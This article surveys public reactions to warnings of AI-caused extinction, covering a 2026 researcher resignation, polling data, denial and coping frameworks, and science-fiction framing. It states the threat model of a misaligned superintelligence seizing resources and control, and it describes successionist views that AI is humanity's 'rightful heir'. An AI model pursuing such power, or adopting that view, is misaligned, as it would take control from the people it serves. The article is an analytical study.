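# Denial, avoidance and fatalism in response to warnings of AI catastrophe

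## The warning and the common reactions to it

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or most people, or permanently takes control of the future from humanity. The argument that this could happen starts with superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at nearly everything, including designing new AI. Several companies are trying to build it. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system pursues the aims its makers intend, a problem researchers call alignment. A superintelligence with other aims might gain money, computers and influence faster than people could take them back.

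The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, rejects the claim that AI could wipe out humanity but gives a fair account of its origins. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for it in *Superintelligence* in 2014. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stated the claim most bluntly in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of top American labs, also signed a statement on extinction risk. Digital Journal's *Doomsday tech* (2026) reports that they wanted the world to take the risk as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war.

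People react to warnings of AI catastrophe in very different ways. Some become frightened, and some of those campaign or change jobs. Others dismiss the claim, accept it but avoid thinking about it, conclude that nobody can change the outcome (fatalism), or judge that the end of humanity would be tolerable, deserved or good (extinction acceptance). Still others have examined the arguments and found them weak. Theirs is a position about AI, so it calls for a reply to their reasoning before any psychological explanation.

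### September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time, 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. One post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), said that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

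In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers inside the labs see the hazard but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

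The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. His own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans was ">10% within the next decade", and he added that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger thought current risks were low and that his figure was about a future without proper safeguards. Hinton, on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September, called the estimate "not unreasonable". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that a percentage from someone with Hubinger's title sounds like an expert measurement, when no field has a track record of predicting such an event.

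Other staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also voiced alarm. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and notes that Amodei then published a plan to keep building AI.

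Some replies targeted Coxon himself. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so definitive "after six weeks on the job", in a post reprinted in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026). Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thought such criticism unfair, since Coxon had spent about three years at the two companies, mostly at OpenAI. He also complained that people were portraying Coxon as a Democratic operative without real evidence. Although he defended Coxon, Marcus rejected the forecast, telling readers that they did not need to worry about extinction by 2030 and that the fixation on it was making AI's real risks worse.

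Outside the profession, the mood was mostly uneasy curiosity, at least around people who write about technology. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) described spending the week answering worried questions from people who seldom talk about AI. Siegler (2026), in *AI's "No Fate" Future*, heard similar questions from his family, and thought that President Trump's staged call-ins to technology conferences, meant to calm the fear, were feeding it. By October, Coleman (2026) reported in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* that more people were taking their anxiety about AI to therapists. These accounts show that indifference is not the public's only response to the warning, but polls, which also find widespread worry, are a better measure of how common each reaction is.

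### Four ways of not being alarmed

Some people do dismiss the warning outright, though. In *If AI could destroy us, why aren’t we screaming?*, the British writer Craig Oliver (2026) describes the trainers at his gym raising the subject unprompted and settling it within thirty seconds. They said that there is always a scare and that it won't happen, then told him to work on his shoulder presses. Their only argument was that earlier scares came to nothing. Marcus and Ball reach a similar conclusion by reasoning about the technology and about who is making the claims.

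Others dismiss the warnings as serving the AI companies' interests. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, argues that when people in the industry say their products could end humanity, they mean that their work is maximally important and deserves enormous investment. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes other versions of this suspicion, in which the companies want to distract people from present harms or want rules that only a few big firms can satisfy. He replies that academics with no company ties are just as worried (in a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half put the chance of extinction or comparable disempowerment at 10% or more), and that the company leaders were saying the same things before they had companies. This is good evidence against the alleged motives, but it doesn't show whether the danger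 is real, since sincere people can all be wrong. The suspicion also had some basis, since both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

Some people avoid thinking about the warning even though they agree with it. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. In a published conversation with Ivanov, he says people keep telling him that he is right, but that they would rather not go further into it because "it sounds really bad to think about this too much". Oliver is also an example, since he sees no choice but to believe the experts, yet he did the shoulder presses.

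His argument is weaker when he sees Londoners reading books and watching cat videos and asks why they aren't screaming. A calm passenger may disbelieve the warning or may never have heard it. In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, Robbins (2026) suggests another possibility, that most people have bigger problems. Putting the rent ahead of superintelligence reflects the issue's low salience (how readily it comes to mind and how highly people rank it against others), and not necessarily avoidance.

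*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an example of fatalism. An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo that superintelligence, which he is helping to build, was something "we cannot stop at this point". The only future he saw after it was permanent rule by a machine, with luck a benevolent one. He did not prefer this, but he feared death more. Teslo was struck by how casually he said it. He is one anonymous man in one conversation, though she writes that she has found the attitude common in San Francisco.

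Acceptance of human extinction has a small literature, where it is called AI successionism. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel's definition from *Vox*: successionists think AI is humanity's "rightful heir", and would hand over the world to it even if people then died out. Torres, a hostile critic, thinks the label is too narrow, because many technologists who reject it still want a new species to replace biological humans, provided that species consists of altered versions of themselves. Rensin (2026), in *We Want AI to Kill Us All*, describes a different strain. He thinks AI will probably not kill everyone, but insists that people long for it to. He draws on Freud to diagnose this longing as a death wish, and does not support extinction himself.

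### Who drew up the lists

Campaigners and sympathisers catalogued these reactions early. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* covers all of them. It says that most people first react with "ridicule, denial and disbelief", and that fear often comes only after long thought. Some people compartmentalise the knowledge and carry on with their days, while others feel hopeless at the size of the problem, as they might after a cancer diagnosis. The page also advises readers on how to deal with people who feel that the end of the world "isn't that big of a deal", a reaction its author has met surprisingly often. It closes by inviting the reader to join PauseAI.

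Igor Ivanov, the other speaker in the conversation with Meindertsma, is a psychotherapist with clients who work on AI safety. His own list covers only dismissal and takes the form of invented characters connected to a technology conference and a podcast. A manager has a career to protect. A scientist deals with every stress by denying its cause. A young researcher drops her slides on extinction after hearing two confident speakers, a podcaster can't picture how the disaster would happen, and a programmer finds the activists overwrought. Ivanov says that rational arguments for scepticism exist and that he is leaving them aside.

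Both men call themselves "AI doomers", and both concede that a pair of sceptics could find just as many delusions in their camp. The PauseAI page is less careful, and says that "the correct explanation" for the warnings is that AI is in fact dangerous, and that people prefer talk of conspiracies and cults mainly because it comforts them. That may be true of some people, but a reader who starts from this assumption can dismiss any objection as fear, however good it is. The lists also contain no counts and no comparison group, so they are best used as observations by people who have had the conversation many times.

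### Denial and coping

Two older frameworks help to sort the observations. Neither has anything to do with AI.

The sociologist Stanley Cohen distinguished three forms of denial in *States of Denial* (2001), his book on how governments and bystanders respond to atrocities and suffering. People in literal denial claim that something did not happen or does not exist. Those in interpretive denial admit the facts but give them a harmless meaning, as when officials say that the army moved villagers for their own protection. Those in implicatory denial accept the facts and their meaning, but not what follows from them for how they should feel or act, as when a man reads about a famine, agrees that it is dreadful and turns the page.

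The gym trainers' reaction fits literal denial, and the "sales pitch" reading fits interpretive denial. Meindertsma's acquaintances, who agree with him but would like to change the subject, are close to a textbook case of implicatory denial.

Cohen, however, was writing about things that had already happened, so anyone who used his scheme could take it for granted that the deniers were wrong. Extinction by AI is a forecast, so calling the statement "AI will not kill everyone" literal denial describes its form without showing that the speaker is mistaken. Interpretive denial is also hard to apply here, since Seymour's reading of the warnings is hardly soothing. He accuses the industry of using an extinction fantasy to hide the damage it is already doing.

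Implicatory denial, by contrast, is too broad a category. It could arguably include Hubinger, who accepts a greater than one in ten chance of human extinction and works at Anthropic. Stanciuc sees a trap in which nobody believes they can stop alone, because stopping would give the lead to whoever worries least. Coxon evidently thought this reasoning was bad, but it is still reasoning about what the danger requires. Fatalism belongs in this category when "there's nothing I can do" serves as an excuse, but not when the fatalist lies awake every night, because he isn't avoiding the feeling. Extinction acceptance barely fits any category. A successionist agrees that humanity may end, understands what that means and draws a practical conclusion from it, so the disagreement is over whether the result would be good.

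In *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* (1984), the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman proposed that someone facing a possible threat makes two judgements. The primary appraisal is about what is at stake and how bad it could be, and the secondary appraisal is about what can be done and whether one has the means to do it. Despite their names, the judgements influence each other and need not come in that order. Together they shape how the person copes. When people think the situation can change, they lean towards problem-focused coping, in which they try to change it. Emotion-focused coping, in which they try to change how they feel about the situation, becomes more likely when they think they can only endure it. Folkman later gave more weight to meaning-focused coping, in which a person finds purpose, trust or perspective while still facing the threat.

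Fatalism is the easiest reaction to fit into this theory, because fatalists see a grave threat and no available remedy, so they can only manage their feelings. The fit is imperfect, though, since the theory mostly concerns what one person can do, and Teslo's informant, who said "we cannot stop", was judging what companies and governments could do together. Avoidance goes with seeing the threat as high and the remedies as poor or uncertain. Meindertsma suspects that people's view of the remedies distorts their view of the threat, so that those who feel powerless find it harder to take in the danger at all. If he is right, PauseAI's closing list of things to do (write a letter, go to a protest) helps readers take in the danger as well as recruiting them.

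Dismissal is harder to classify. Under the framework, a person who hears the warning and finds it implausible has judged that there is no threat, and so has nothing to cope with. But a person who first feels afraid and then talks himself into finding it implausible is engaged in emotion-focused coping. The two may say the same words, so an observer would need to know whether fear came before the doubt, which a remark at the gym does not reveal. It is also unclear whether accepting extinction is a form of coping. Meindertsma takes the computer scientist Richard Sutton to be saying that AI will become the dominant form of life and that this is good, and he regards such views as another way of coping. But Meindertsma opposes these views and is both paraphrasing Sutton and guessing at his motives, and Sutton may simply value different things.

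Coxon's resignation and Sanders's bill are problem-focused coping, whatever their merits. But people move between ways of coping. Meindertsma thought about AI safety for years without feeling frightened. After seeing OpenAI's GPT-4, he made himself picture how things could go wrong in his own life, and for about two months he cried every few days. He now campaigns against the danger, and says that every once in a while he has to stick his head in the sand to function.

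## What surveys show about how common each reaction is

Few Americans say that AI poses no risk of destroying humanity, and a majority put the risk at moderate or higher. These findings come from an online poll that Public First, a London firm, ran for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, days after Coxon resigned. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of the 2,064 US adults thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from a Russian state outlet, adds that 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. The remaining 15% or so, about twice the share who saw no risk, could not answer.

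Doubt about the industry's motives is slightly more common than denial. About half of the respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make the products look more powerful or important. A smaller share, 22%, saw little or no risk, so at least some of those who suspect marketing probably either see a real danger or are unsure.

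Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, calls the 17% at the top of the scale fatalistic. But people can expect a disaster and still believe it can be prevented. A campaigner, a fatalist and someone who would welcome the end of humanity could all tick "almost certain". In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause development because AI is already "good enough", while 31% wanted to continue for its benefits. Many of the 17% may have been among those who wanted a pause.

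Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found even more worry with a softer question. It reported that 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Many of the 73% who were concerned may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or governments rather than the machine takeover that Coxon and Hubinger had in mind.

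Two other September polls covered related questions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, a much less severe outcome than the end of humanity. From 18 to 21 September, The Economist and the polling company YouGov asked about the risks of AI in general. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called those risks "very serious", though they could just as well have been thinking of jobs or fake videos.

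### The trend since 2023

YouGov has the longest series of American surveys on human extinction from AI. It asks people how concerned they are, if at all, by "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". On 3 April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults, and 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat). When YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question on 20 November that year, 43% were concerned, and the share who were not at all concerned had grown from 17% to 23%.

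Concern then seems to have fallen further. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36% of 1,110 adults surveyed in late November and early December 2024 were very or somewhat concerned about the same possibility. If that survey belongs to YouGov's series, concern fell by ten percentage points in twenty months, while the models were getting much better.

By September 2026 worry had risen again, at least among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023. The share of conservatives who were concerned barely changed, going from 45% to 44%.

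The gap is hard to explain by differences in knowledge of the technology, since both camps had lived with it for the same three years. One plausible reason is that President Trump has dismissed the warnings and made AI development a national priority, so people now hear the question as partly about him, though no poll here tests this. The divide also depends on the question asked. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, and Landymore notes that the "almost certain" answer was equally common in both groups.

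The British record is longer but comes from a different question. Since 2016, YouGov (2023) has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. In 2016, 5% chose robots or AI. That share rose by ten points in the year to 2023, after years of little attention to the option. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after the warnings of September 2026, found that worry about AI had grown in Britain too.

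### How the question changes the answer

The share of people who appear to take extinction by AI seriously can range from less than a tenth to nearly three quarters, depending on what a survey asks and which answers are counted. Four more surveys show this variation. A Yahoo/YouGov poll from autumn 2025, reported by Android Central, asked Americans how likely various AI futures were. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents the results of a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave 1,128 US adults a list of possible causes of extinction. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, instead asked 1,452 British adults to fill in three blank spaces with the most likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years.

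| What people had to do | Who and when | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | US adults, September 2026 | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Rate the risk of AI destroying humanity as moderate or higher | US adults, September 2026 | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| Call it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity" | US adults, autumn 2025 | 53% | Android Central |
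| Call it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | US registered voters, May–June 2026 | 27% | Jain |
| Pick AI from a list as one of up to three likeliest causes of extinction | US adults, August 2025 | 16% | YouGov |
| Write down AI, unprompted, as one of three likeliest causes | British adults, July–August 2024 | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| Name AI as one of their two top issues | US registered voters, May–June 2026 | 6% | Jain |

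The rows differ in date, country and sample as well as in wording, so their figures can be compared only roughly. Still, no plausible change in public mood between 2024 and 2026 would produce differences this large.

"Concerned" gets the highest figure but is the hardest answer to interpret. People can be concerned because they think the event is probable, or because it would be so terrible that even a small chance matters. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred may therefore be very concerned. The poll would also count a fatalist with the sceptics if he puts the chance at one in two but is no longer concerned.

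Asking about likelihood removes that ambiguity but introduces another, because people readily call things "somewhat likely". In a 2023 YouGov survey, 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The figures were 70% for nuclear weapons, 62% for an act of God and 25% for an alien invasion, so many respondents seem to have meant only that they could imagine these things happening.

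Even two questions about likelihood can give very different results. The 53% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll is about double the 27% in The Argument's, which came more than half a year later. One poll sampled registered voters and the other all adults, but the difference in wording probably matters more. People often say that social media or greed is destroying humanity without expecting anyone to die of it, whereas "extinct" is hard to read as a metaphor. The Yahoo/YouGov poll also listed the statement with others about AI's future powers, including one that AI would help to cure cancer and stop climate change, which 60% thought likely. Some people may have been agreeing only that AI will have very large effects.

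A condition in the question can also raise agreement. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2025. Half thought it very likely that advanced AI would do significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Someone who fully expects those safeguards to arrive can agree with that without being worried.

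AI looks like a much smaller threat when people choose from a list of dangers. Respondents to an August 2025 survey had three choices, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% an asteroid and 16% AI. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose AI (18% to 12%), the reverse of the later split on concern. This doesn't necessarily mean Republicans feared AI more, because 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, leaving Republicans with more choices for other dangers.

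The share of people naming AI as an extinction risk was lowest when they had to write in their own answers. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 58% of Britons wrote down climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% cosmic events such as asteroids, and 9% AI. The AI figure was about half the 17% who had picked it from YouGov's list in Britain the year before. In an earlier Existential Risk Observatory survey that also used open questions, about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI.

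AI's drop in the British survey is informative because climate change rose, from 38% when people chose from a list to 58% when they filled in blanks. Higher numbers were to be expected for every item, since nearly everyone filled all three blanks, while people choosing from the list tended to pick about two items. Rethink Priorities offers two explanations for AI's drop and calls both speculative. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, and then find it plausible, or they may think of it but leave it out because naming it would look silly. More news coverage might bring AI to mind, but overcoming embarrassment would require other people to mention it first.

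### A study that seems to disagree

In March 2026, the headline *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) contradicted most of these polls. The article described a paper in the Journal of Technology in Behavioral Science by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, who asked 402 US residents how far they agreed with statements such as "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world." Most disagreed, and attitudes to AI were positive on the whole.

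Although the paper was new, Guingrich and Graziano had collected its data in June 2023, when fewer than half of Americans told YouGov they were concerned, so the results were fairly close to polls of the time. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and most were between 25 and 44. The researchers randomly assigned one group to spend at least ten minutes with a chatbot just before the survey. A pleasant chat might have influenced their answers about AI taking over the world, even if it didn't change their views of superintelligence.

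The remaining difference is in what people had to affirm. People could disagree with "I worry that AI will take over the world" simply because they didn't feel that worry. The 26% who told Public First that the risk was moderate could honestly disagree with it, just as people who insure their houses against fire may not worry about a fire. The study and the later polls can both be right, since the study measured felt worry in 2023 and the polls mostly measured judged risk in 2026.

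Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who were lonelier or scored higher on neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood) took a more negative view of AI's effects, while sociable and agreeable people took a more positive one. This correlation doesn't show that anxious people overrate the danger or that cheerful people underrate it, because it isn't evidence of how large the danger is.

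### Reading a low number and a high one

The 7% who see no risk include both people in literal denial and people who have reasons for their disbelief, along with anyone who was clicking through a long questionnaire about something they had never considered. To separate these groups, a pollster would have to ask people for their reasons and, ideally, interview the same people before and after they heard the warning.

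The people who answered "don't know" are equally mixed. Some may have reasonably felt unable to judge a question on which researchers disagree so widely, and others may have preferred not to think about it.

Nobody knows how firmly people hold the high estimates of AI risk they give in surveys. Rethink Priorities asked Americans to estimate the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. The median answer was about 15%, but the most common answer was only about 1%. Reporting only the median hides the large group who think the danger is close to zero. Few people probably had a figure in mind before they were asked.

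Attitudes to AI in general also look unsettled. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported in July that uncertainty about AI was shaping Americans' moral views of it. Almost half (49.5%) disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 35.6% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create it. These answers fit a public that sees a serious risk but also wants benefits such as new medicines better than they fit one that expects AI to kill it.

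Even a firm majority would not settle whether the danger is real. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) warns against treating majority opinion in the Politico poll as a proxy for reality, and the warning applies just as much to a majority of sceptics.

### Belief, priorities and behaviour

The Argument's poll allows the most direct comparison between people's beliefs and their priorities, because it asked the same voters about both. It found that 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but 25% thought so and did not rank AI among their top two issues, which leaves only about 2% who did both. In total, 6% of voters ranked AI in their top two, so roughly two thirds of them did not think extinction likely.

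The headline of Jain's piece overstates the result by saying that the 25% "don't care". A voter who gave the only two places to the cost of living and health care might have put AI third. Jain himself suggests that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. The poll also predates the September warnings, so the ranking may have changed.

People who worry about AI tend to worry most about jobs. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear in every state. Overall, 64% feared job loss and 56% feared growing mentally dependent on AI. As an AI company, Anthropic has an interest in how such results look, but an independent poll also found widespread concern about jobs. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*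 that about eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many want it to protect workers. A truck driver from Minnesota told them he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks.

Support for action is broad when it requires nothing of the respondent. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Support was lower when Public First asked about a larger sacrifice. According to Sputnik, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI in exchange for safer systems, while 37% would rather take the risk and keep the lead. Both results are opinions about what others should do.

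People are using AI more, but their opinion of it has stayed poor. The March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 27% of Americans had never used AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier, and that the share using them to analyse data had risen from 17% to 27%. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 67% had used AI at least a few times in the past month, although the public's outlook on AI was negative. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites an Ipsos poll in which 63% said AI products made them nervous and 63% expected to use AI more.

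Continuing to use AI tools is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe in the danger, because one person who gives up a chatbot does almost nothing to stop superintelligence. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. Perhaps using the tools makes their power easier to believe in, or perhaps people who follow AI closely both use it and hear more warnings.

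Protest would be a better test, since it takes effort and is directed at the companies and governments that could change course. If 17% of American adults are almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, that is more than 40 million people, and one in a thousand of them would make a crowd of over 40,000. A photograph with Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group holding signs outside New York City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. One photograph doesn't measure turnout, though, and most people never protest, even about dangers they plainly believe in.

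## Dismissing the warning as science fiction

Some people stop considering the warning once they recognise it as the plot of a film. Dismissing it this way relies on habits of thought that usually work well, so doing so doesn't make anyone foolish, or even wrong.

Yudkowsky, one of the people now giving the warning, wrote an early account of these habits. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) collected decades of experiments on human judgement and applied them to dangers that threaten everyone. He noted that there was no experimental literature on extinction itself, so he drew on research involving floods, smoke and wheels of fortune.

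### From the warning to the film plot

Many people know dangerous AI from films before they hear any argument about it. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) quotes a study in which researchers asked people for their impressions of the term AI. Most described films, naming Skynet from *The Terminator*, HAL from *2001* and the machines of *The Matrix*. Films also often show AI as humanlike robots. *Position* (2024), a paper against exaggerated claims about AI, cites a count of the robots in 134 highly rated science-fiction films. Of the 108 AI robots, 74 had a human shape, and 68 of those could interact at close to a human level.

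Yudkowsky thought that images from films affect people's estimates even when they know the images are fiction. He compared this to an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 15 and 45% when it stopped at 65. A two-hour film might influence people more than a random number does. Yudkowsky observed that reporters treat *The Terminator* as something that has happened once and might happen again, rather than as prophecy.

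People who take Skynet as a precedent may fear AI more, but others may dismiss the warning because it resembles the film. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) argues that critics often make the second mistake and attack film plots as if they were scientific hypotheses. Skynet is malevolent and hunts people down, whereas serious authors such as Bostrom worry about an indifferent AI that would harm people while pursuing something else. The objection that machines have no reason to hate us therefore applies only to the film's scenario.

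Resemblance to a story is still some reason for doubt. Storytellers add detail to make events convincing, but every added detail makes the whole less probable. Detail has misled professional forecasters too. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations that year. The second group gave a higher figure, although the combination can't be more likely than the break alone. A listener is therefore right to discount a detailed tale of how AI takes over, and equally right to discount detailed reassurance. This reason for doubt applies much less to the general claim that something of the kind could go wrong.

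Once listeners set the film aside, they have to imagine the real event, and they have no memory of anything like it. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky's best example is flooding. People on flood plains turn down insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily, and they seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams prevent the small floods that keep people careful, so average yearly damage goes up. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so Yudkowsky inferred that people probably underestimate the risk of one.

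Missing images seem to be only part of the problem. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used AI to build personalised simulations of two long-term policy risks, one involving satellites and the other science funding. In both experiments, the simulations made the risks feel closer than an expert's written scenario did, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. The effect on attitudes was less reliable. Neither risk was anything like extinction, but the result suggests that people can picture a danger well without changing their opinion.

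People sometimes dismiss a claim without checking it because it sounds too strange. When the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that a fission chain reaction could be used to build weapons, Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" because he thought the possibility too remote to investigate. A few years later, Fermi led the team that built the first reactor. Dismissing strange claims saves a lot of time because most of them are wrong, but it fails when a claim sounds absurd only because nothing like it has happened yet.

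The scale of the predicted catastrophe may make the warning seem even stranger. Yudkowsky noticed that people who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris can calmly discuss the death of everyone, as though it belonged to a "separate magisterium" of myths, prophecies and novels. This was a personal observation, not an experimental result.

### Laughter at the White House

People who are unsure whether a claim is absurd look at how others react to it. On 29 March 2023, hundreds of technologists and researchers published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. A reporter raised the letter at the White House the next day. The official transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (White House, 2023), marks no laughter at his first question, which was whether the government would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre replied by summarizing the administration's existing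 plans.

He then quoted an expert who thought that, without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" Jean-Pierre and other reporters laughed. The reporter asked, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She said there was a comprehensive process in place, and after more laughter she thanked him "for the drama". The next reporter apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic" and asked about Evan Gershkovich, an American journalist whom Russia had just detained.

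Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies the reporter as Peter Doocy and the expert as Yudkowsky, who had written that universal death was "the obvious thing that would happen". PauseAI cites the scene as an example of people laughing off the risk, but that may be too simple, since Doocy phrased his question as a comic understatement and Jean-Pierre first remarked on his delivery. She also said the administration was taking the matter very seriously. Some of the reporters were probably laughing at Doocy. Even so, anyone there who privately wondered whether the claim was true learned that their colleagues found it funny.

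An old experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley shows how strong such cues can be. They let smoke seep into a room where people were waiting. Of those who waited alone, 75% reported it. When three unsuspecting people waited together, someone reported it only 38% of the time, compared with the roughly 98% expected if each had behaved like a person alone. When subjects waited with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it.

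The usual explanation is that people hide their own alarm while they check whether anyone else is alarmed, so everybody sees calm faces. Yudkowsky suspected that the same thing happens with the risk of extinction, and that people who ask why nobody is doing anything are part of the reason. The comparison is imperfect because Latané and Darley's subjects could see the smoke, while a listener can't see a superintelligence and so may depend even more on other people's faces.

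A serious audience might have the opposite effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, and those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. People who attend such an event aren't typical, as their initial estimate shows, and a before-and-after survey can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being in that audience.

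### Whether fiction raises or lowers fear

Both the people who warn of AI catastrophe and their critics blame films, but for opposite effects. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, write that stories like *I, Robot* have fuelled "mass hysteria" about a robot doomsday. Two of the three work at Holistic AI, a company in the field. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, thinks that audiences suspend their disbelief for the film and many never resume it. But PauseAI argues that people learn from films to expect a hero, a struggle and a happy ending, and so underrate the danger.

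The best experiment on the question is a survey of 1,000 Americans about whether to ban autonomous weapons, which Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe on the political science site Good Authority. They found that calling the weapons "killer robots" didn't make people more hostile to them. They also asked people which science-fiction films they had seen. Half the sample got this question before the questions about weapons, so that film robots would be fresh in their minds, and the other half got it afterwards. The order made no significant difference overall, but people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially when the film questions came first.

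Keen viewers choose their own films, so something other than the films could explain their greater opposition. The effect of question order is better evidence, but it applies only to these committed fans. When Carpenter and Young let people explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

By contrast, a study reported by Penn State found that older adults who could recall more robots from films had more positive attitudes to robots, even when the robots they recalled weren't friendly. Familiarity with film robots may affect attitudes more than how the films portray them.

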